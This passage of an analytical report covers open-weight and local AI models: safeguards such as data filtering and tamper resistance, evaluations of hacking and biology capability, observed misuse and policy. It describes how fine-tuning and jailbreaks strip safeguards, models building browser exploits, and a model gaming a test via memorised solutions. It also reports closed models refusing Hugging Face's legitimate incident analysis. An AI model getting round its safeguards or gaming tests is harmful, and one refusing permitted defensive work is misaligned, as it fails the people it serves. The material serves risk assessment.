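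The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on the kind of text the filter had removed. They held up well for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens, while earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful topics.

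Filtering should also survive 4-bit rounding better than unlearning does, because rounding can't restore knowledge that was never in the weights.

However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models were trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text were available. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle, because the dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. This obstacle probably protects best against novices, since experts could assemble the text more easily, though they also need the model's help less.

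A filtered model can still use facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the right abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the relevant information. A local agent with web search could therefore fill some of the gaps in its knowledge by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could find the same information without the model, although the model might still help them understand it.

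Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text were not consistently harder to misuse, probably because being rude or compliant doesn't depend on a small set of facts. Adding false information didn't help much either. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents with deliberate errors about biological threats, the models often scored higher on the biology questions.

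### Newer forms of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens about a target subject from training data, so a document about school sports could lose its paragraph on treating concussion but keep the rest. They tested this on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, using models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

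Undoing the token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method. Rathi and Radford could still teach the token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, and it then refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model learned this poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of the removed documents to make a model actively worse at the unwanted subject. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on the text it keeps. After every 50 of these steps, DETER adds one that increases the error on the removed text. In simplified form, with θ for the weights and η for the step size:

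ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (slope of the error on kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × (slope of the error on removed text)

The number c sets the strength of the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as their test subject, and measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million with DETER. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest, and the models' predictions of general text changed little.

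By this measure, filtering alone offers very little protection, since 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel. DETER raises the amount to about twenty novels. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models and tested whether they could answer questions. A model that predicts medical text well can't necessarily answer medical questions.

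Filtering may be weakest for specialised biology models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data that left out viral proteins. This made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model. The missing data is also likely to be easier to find than weapons-related text, because the sequences came from a standard research database.

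*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that doesn't require perfect labels. The developer trains a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a designated set of weights, and can then delete those weights. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, this did less damage to other knowledge than filtering did when both removed the same amount of biology. Maiwald and colleagues note that this approach also lets one training run produce a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

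### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach leaves the training data alone and tries to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. The best-known method is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It rehearses attacks during training:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
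2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove it.
3. Measure how much of the safeguard is left, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. Train on ordinary text at the same time, to preserve general ability.
5. Repeat hundreds of times with different attacks.

The training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

λ₁ × (harm still possible after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (damage to general ability)

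The choice of training objective mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, it learned to produce very large errors at the start of an attack, but the attacker soon reduced them. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text worked throughout the simulated attacks.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 26 attacks. For biosecurity questions, a lower score is better, and guessing would score 25%.

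| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biosecurity, before attacks | Biosecurity, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept most of its effect after tampering that removed nearly all of RMU's, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by over 12 points. Few developers would accept that loss in a model they want people to use. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

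Later tests were less encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. Tampering could push every model, including five with special defences, above 0.74 while preserving at least 90% of its general ability. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on a test of harder academic questions, compared with 45% for the original. The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood every attack.

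Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, so their results don't directly contradict TAR's better results on knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues cite two other studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. Developers can design a defence only against attacks they have thought of, and an attacker can study the finished model and keep trying others.

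These methods may still help when someone fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and accidentally weakens its refusals. In a test with a much weaker attack, a carefully tuned defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

### Testing the worst version others could make

A developer that can't prevent tampering can at least estimate the effects before publishing the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. The company made private versions of the model that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

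OpenAI calls its threshold for serious concern "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below this threshold in both domains, so o3 served as a point of comparison.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other tests. It averaged about the same as o3 on four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the harder challenges. None of the models, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon, which a little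 more training on hacking would not fix.

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model, such as DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. The modified version was generally the strongest, but only slightly. OpenAI didn't give the other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

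According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability in either domain. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study also casts doubt on whether light filtering works. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction. A model may learn most of what a dataset contains from half of its text.

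A test like this covers only the methods the researchers try. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better agent software, more expert data or a combination of several models could produce stronger results. Restoring the documents that OpenAI filtered out could also do so. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, each release adds little, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists.

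Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well safeguards for open-weight models work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

### Releasing a model in stages

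A developer can also announce a model but delay releasing its weights. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs.

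The delay applied only to the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model was available through Z.ai's paid services, where the company could still filter requests and ban accounts. The article contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have no plan to publish the weights.

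Two weeks is enough to find and fix some flaws, but many computer owners take longer than that to install updates. The more important benefit may be that Z.ai could still have strengthened the safeguards or kept the weights private if its partners had found a serious problem. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model.

Home users gained little from the release of GLM-5.3, which is the same size as GLM-5.2 and far too large for a gaming graphics card. A staged release could matter more for a small model, because far more people could run it as soon as the weights came out.

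### What licences and download sites can enforce

A licence sets legal conditions for using a model, but the file works the same whether or not people obey them. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute them as long as they keep the copyright notice. Other licences prohibit certain uses, such as developing weapons. These terms can restrain a company that hosts a model openly to some extent, because the developer can identify the company and sue. They do little to stop an anonymous person running the model on a gaming graphics card, because nobody is likely to notice the breach.

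Download sites have somewhat more practical control. They can make users register and accept conditions before downloading, remove files, and ban people who upload forbidden files. But removing a file doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Wallace and colleagues note that many open-weight models have publicly available versions with their refusals removed.

Controls on datasets may be more useful. Researchers must apply for access to the biology dataset used for *Deep Ignorance*, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filter removed. Someone trying to restore a filtered model's missing knowledge would need text like this, so restricting it could help protect the model even after anyone can download the weights.

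## Tested and observed misuse of open-weight and local models

A determined user can get past most of the safeguards that remain after a model is downloaded, so the danger of a published model depends mainly on what people can do with it that they couldn't do before. Open-weight models have quickly become more useful for hacking. By autumn 2026, one could turn published security fixes into working attacks on a major web browser, but it is far too large to run on a gaming graphics card. The clearest harm from models on home computers began earlier and involves images.

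### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the extra risk that publishing a model creates, compared with what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask assessors to name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk open models add, consider how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state their assumptions.

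They applied this to two threats. They judged that open models added little risk in automated bug-finding, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. Suppose criminals break into 100 companies a year with existing tools, and 130 after the release of a new open-weight model. The model's marginal risk is the 30 extra break-ins a year. If another developer publishes an equally capable model a month later, the second model's marginal risk may be close to zero, even though criminals could do just as much damage with it.

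People can already use large open-weight models through a host or on rented chips, so a version of one that fits on a gaming card gives them no new ability. The marginal risk of running it at home is that there is no longer a host or chip-rental company that might notice what they are doing.

### How well open-weight models can hack

AISI based its estimate of the hacking lag on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that usually require over ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

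The other test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long task on track.

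Kimi K3 did better a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a route through it, so success shows only that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it a way in.

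GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was a much bigger step. The table shows results on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards taking control. The middle column's scores come from CAISI, including its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the right column's come from Japan's AI Safety Institute.

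| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | about 61% | 52.1% |

CAISI counted the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3, while the Japanese institute allowed only one, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Even so, GLM-5.3 seems roughly level on average with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. A gap remains on the most serious outcome, in which the model runs code of its own choosing. GLM-5.3 achieved this on 7 of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test, while the best closed models averaged 20 in the tests for the Kimi K3 report.

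In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 scored only 3.8%, well below its predecessor. The institute found from its logs that the model had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to the model, and the score rose to 52.1%. An attacker can make a similar adjustment, so a low score on one test is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

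Scores can also be too high, because these flaws are public and the model may have seen solutions to them in training. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the security company Irregular found that code recalled from memory had contributed to about 80% of GLM-5.3's successful runs on a different bug-finding test. Irregular also tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, and memory is less likely to explain this result.

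Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, compared with an average gap of four months on Epoch AI's general index. Barry's estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range from July, perhaps because closed models had made an unusually large jump in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, also concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete attacks by itself and that its safeguards are easy to bypass.

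Refusals made little difference in any of these tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose but none of ten tasks that only asked it to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. GLM-5.2 also refused nothing in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Closed models are an imperfect baseline, though. The same article reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, found them vulnerable too, and identified hundreds of jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request.

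None of the open-weight models in these tests fits on a gaming graphics card, and it is hard to guess how a 27B model would do. Home-sized models are probably weaker at long tasks, which would hurt them most on the simulated networks. But Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from further training, and that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. Further training doesn't make a model larger, so a developer could plausibly produce a similar jump in a home-sized one, perhaps without intending to.

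### How long an attack would take at home

AISI allowed each attempt on the simulated network up to 100 million tokens. That sounds like far too many for a home machine. A gaming card that writes 60 tokens a second would take 19 days to write them all:

100,000,000 ÷ 60 = 1.67 million seconds = 19.3 days

But an agent reads far more than it writes. Each time it runs a command, it sends the model the whole conversation so far, and all of that text counts towards the total. AISI's costs put a limit on how much of the total was writing. An attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85, and Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens written, so the model could have written at most about 3.4 million tokens, which a home card could write in 16 hours.

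The card would also have to read the other 96.6 million tokens. The RTX 5090 read about 26,000 tokens a second with a 4B model, and a 27B model needs nearly seven times as much arithmetic, so reading them would take about seven hours. It might take much less, because most of the text is the same each time and a program can keep it in the KV cache. The estimate is rough because very long texts slow the card down, but one attempt should take about a day rather than 19 days.

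Home hardware therefore limits which models people can run much more than how long they can run them. Someone with the workstation described earlier, which has about 550 GB of main memory, could run GLM-5.2. At 15 tokens a second, generating 3.4 million tokens would take 2.6 days, plus a lot of time to process the input. Few people own such a machine, but they can pay to use a hosted model instead. AISI estimates that an attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 at its developer's prices, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For an attacker, the main advantage of a home graphics card is that no company has a record of how it was used.

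### Turning security fixes into attacks

The most striking test so far used Mozilla's Firefox browser. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the new code before most users receive the update. In the meantime, anyone who studies the code can work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have it. Exploiting this interval, called the patch gap, used to take a lot of time and expertise.

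*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. If a user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

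Starting from scratch would cost more. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including its experiments and the test environment, and about another $100,000 on Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on October 27.

It is less clear how much of this risk comes from publishing the weights. Closed models could already do something similar. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and that its public models could also build some with their safeguards switched off. GLM-5.3 gave this ability to people Anthropic would not have approved. But Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through paid services and presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked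 their requests. An attacker could probably have done the same without the weights. Publishing them mattered mostly because providers can no longer prevent this use by improving their filters.

A home machine would also have been too slow for this attack. The Japanese institute's estimates work out to about $0.33 per million tokens for GLM-5.3, so $1,000 would buy some 3 billion tokens, enough for thirty of AISI's attempts. A gaming card would need a day for each attempt and a month for all thirty, even if it could hold a model that was good enough, and Firefox now ships an update every week. Slow hardware is therefore a serious obstacle for someone who has to finish an attack before the next update, but little obstacle for someone looking for a flaw that nobody else knows about.

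### Malware that uses a model

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, a type of program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The program, which ESET called PromptLock, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write parts of its code during an attack. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. They had uploaded it to a virus-scanning site during testing, and it had no victims.

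The model takes up about 13 GB, so it fits on a 16 GB gaming card. The researchers put a complete attack at about 23,000 tokens, which such a card could generate in six and a half minutes. PromptLock therefore shows that a model that fits on a home computer is good enough for simple ransomware, but criminals already had plenty of ransomware that works without one. Code that changes every time may be harder for antivirus programs to recognise, but the malware needs either a 13 GB file or a connection to a machine that has one, and defenders can look for both.

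A month earlier, Ukraine's computer emergency response team had reported a real case in which government officials were emailed malware called LameHug. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. LameHug used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, to generate commands for collecting information and documents. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model is 18 GB and would run on a 24 GB card, but the attackers used it through Hugging Face, which could in principle have logged their requests and cut them off. They could have written such simple commands themselves, so the model's marginal risk was small here too.

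Later reports are vaguer about where the models ran. Axios mentions a finding by the security company Dream that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, but not whether they ran them locally. The Japanese institute refers to reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud machines they had hijacked. The usual arguments about cost overlook this alternative to home hardware, in which somebody else pays for the chips. However, the machines' owner may eventually notice the bill, a risk that attackers avoid if they use their own graphics card.

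The surveillance platform that Anthropic found in Mali is a firmer example of local use. But its customer was a state agency, and governments can usually afford servers, so it probably mattered little whether the models would have fit on a gaming card.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The image models that people misuse most have long been small enough to run on home computers. The original Stable Diffusion, published in August 2022, has about a billion weights, which take up roughly 2 GB at 16 bits. An ordinary gaming graphics card can generate an image with it in seconds.

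In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, investigated a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Most of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed, then make as many images as they liked offline, with no chance of detection.

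Video followed once the models improved, with the IWF finding 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The figures include only videos that analysts came across and don't measure how many were made on home machines. Closed services can also fail to prevent abuse imagery. In January 2026, the IWF reported criminal images of children that appeared to come from Grok, xAI's closed model.

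The marginal risk is still much clearer here than for malware. Before these models existed, making a convincing fake took skill with photo-editing software and a lot of time for each picture. People can also fine-tune an image model on a few photographs of a real child, including a past victim of abuse, and then produce new images of that child indefinitely. A provider could filter such requests and report whoever made them, but when the model runs on a home computer, nobody can intervene until the images leave it.

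### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests of which questions models will answer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks that could serve both legitimate and harmful research.

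These results provide little evidence about marginal risk. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were right. Measuring what the model adds would require comparing people who use it with similar people who have only a search engine and textbooks, which neither evaluation did. OpenAI at least compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models in its worst-case tests, and found that it added little beyond them.

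A model small enough to run at home is probably less useful for biology than for hacking, partly because small models store few obscure facts. Hacking also gives quick feedback, because an exploit either works or fails, so a weak model can make hundreds of attempts until one succeeds. A mistake in a laboratory protocol may take weeks to show up, and a novice may not be able to tell what went wrong. This could change if small models become much better at guiding laboratory work, but none of these tests covers laboratory guidance.

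### What defenders gain

Open-weight models also help defenders, and a fair estimate of their marginal risk has to subtract that benefit. In the summer of 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

Open-weight models have practical advantages for this. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a company under attack has to analyse logs and vulnerability reports that it may not want to send to an outside service. Closed models may also refuse. SaferAI couldn't get Claude Opus 4.7 through a hacking test, and a company trying to reproduce an attack on its own systems could easily have the same trouble. But a company that runs its own model has to do its own logging and monitoring.

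GLM-5.2 seems good enough for defensive security work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as leading American models when two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested it on investigating incidents and finding bugs. But it needs a server, which a large company can afford more easily than a small clinic or a volunteer software project. Smaller defenders like these would benefit most from a capable model that runs on ordinary hardware.

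Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. Mozilla is more optimistic, concluding in *The zero-days are numbered*, after using a closed model to find flaws in Firefox, that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively.

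Both views fit the evidence if they apply to different defenders. Mozilla has specialists and can send an update to all its users, but GLM-5.3 still got into six versions of its browser. Many organisations run old software that nobody updates. A better bug-finding model does little for them because they haven't installed the fixes that already exist. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains overall, but recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

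### Black October and a sceptic's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3, was also sceptical of the alarm about open-weight hacking models. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), he noted that people had given similar warnings about GPT-2 and GPT-4. He also thought hardware would limit the danger. He roughly guessed that a model like Mythos had 8 trillion weights and would need about 100 data-centre chips, costing around $10,000 a day. He expected such a model to give the best attackers better tools, but not to make every teenager with an internet connection a capable hacker.

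Lambert's hardware argument has held up poorly. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score about four months later, with less than a tenth of the weights he had assumed. He was right that most teenagers couldn't run such a model on their own computers, since GLM-5.3 doesn't fit on a gaming card. But Epoch's $1,000 attacks needed only a paid account, so attackers don't have to run the model on their own hardware.

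In early autumn, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if someone had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting program GitLab, and people called it "Black October".

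In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for that. He gives more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than disaster. He also points out that an exploit is only one step. A criminal using Epoch's Firefox attack, for example, would still have to get people to visit the web page.

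This seems a reasonable response to ambiguous evidence. Defenders often find and report the flaws that are disclosed, so a wave of disclosures could mean that the software is becoming safer. Lambert gives no evidence that open-weight models in particular found these flaws, and closed models were finding them at the same time. Events could clearly disprove his prediction that open-weight models will not cripple essential computer systems, but two months without a disaster is too short a test, especially as attackers may need time to build tools around a new model.

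### What missing reports can and can't tell us

Lambert's point about the lack of public evidence raises a problem for every kind of local misuse. Providers can report misuse they find in their logs, but only the user sees a local model's logs. Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of AI misuse that involves closed models.

The absence of known cases can be weak evidence that people have prepared few attacks with local models. Suppose investigators have only a 1% chance of discovering each case. If there had been 300, the chance that they had identified none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding none would not rule out a few hundred real cases. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the same reasoning would rule out more than about four.

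How much we can infer from a lack of reports therefore depends on how visible the harm would be. If someone used an open-weight model to shut down a country's hospitals, everyone would know about the shutdown, even if nobody could identify the model. The absence of such events is evidence that open-weight models hadn't caused a catastrophe of that kind by late 2026, but we can't infer from it whether thefts have gone unnoticed or whether attackers have found flaws they are waiting to use.

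Sexual abuse imagery is an unusual form of misuse because people share it, so the IWF can count some of the images without seeing how anyone made them. The police can also find models and images on computers they seize. Someone who used a local model to plan a biological attack might leave no sign of it outside their own computer until they tried to buy materials or told someone.

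## What developers and governments can do, and the case for local models

Most proposed controls on AI apply to companies or data centres, so they have little effect once a model fits on hardware that people already own. Rules strict enough to keep capable models off home computers would also take away several benefits of local use.

### What local models give their users

A developer can change or withdraw a closed model suddenly, as users of Claude Fable 5 learned in June 2026. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that when a question touched on a restricted subject, an older model answered instead. Anthropic told users about the switch for every subject except distillation. Two days after the launch, it apologised and made that switch visible too. The next day, after Amazon had reported a jailbreak, the White House imposed export controls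 covering all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to comply with and withdrew Fable and Mythos from everyone.

The models later returned, but anyone who had built a product on Fable had to find a substitute in the meantime. A model on the user's own disk keeps working the same way until the user replaces it, even on a ship or during a network outage.

Local models can also do legitimate work that closed services refuse. Hugging Face first tried using closed models to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's test agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending real attack commands. Uren reports that with GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, the company went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Its sensitive data also stayed in the company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise considers open models important for sensitive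 data and regulated work.

Researchers need a model's weights for many experiments, and a closed service usually gives outsiders only text. Kaya could reverse the signs of a model's rounding errors, and Hossain and colleagues could tamper with 21 models, only because they had the weights.

The broadest argument is about power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". But owning a copy gives people less independence than this suggests. As Alexander notes, they can't improve on an open-weight model as a frontier company could, and they still depend on a few developers to publish the next one.

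A company can get most of these benefits by running a large open-weight model on its own servers, but individuals can get most of them only from a model small enough to run at home.

### Privacy compared with an encrypted service

Ordinary encryption protects a message only on its way to the server, where the provider decrypts it. Hosts such as Maple AI go further, with a technique called confidential computing:

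1. The processor keeps the model's working memory encrypted, so the host's staff can't read it.
2. The chip signs a statement that identifies the software it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The user's app checks the signature, and compares the software with a published version, before it sends anything.

The user still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the connection between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, which could let a dishonest host forge the signed statement. The host can also see who connects, when, and roughly how much text they send. (Another technique, homomorphic encryption, lets a server calculate with data it can't decrypt, but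 it is far too slow for large language models.)

A local model avoids these weaknesses but has others. Malware or a thief can read conversations stored on the computer, and an agent that searches the web reveals its searches.

For people who mainly don't want a company to read their chats or train on them, a sealed service gives most of the protection of running a model locally, and its model is much better. A local model makes more sense for someone who fears the host itself or a government that could pressure it.

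### Compute thresholds

Governments can require safety work from developers who use more than a certain amount of computing to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

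Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some lighter duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

Almost every home-sized model falls below the threshold. The earlier rule of six operations per weight per training token gives these estimates, using the developers' published figures:

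| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 15 trillion | 0.07 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1 | 37B | 14.8 trillion | 0.33 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-32B | 33B | 36 trillion | 0.71 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

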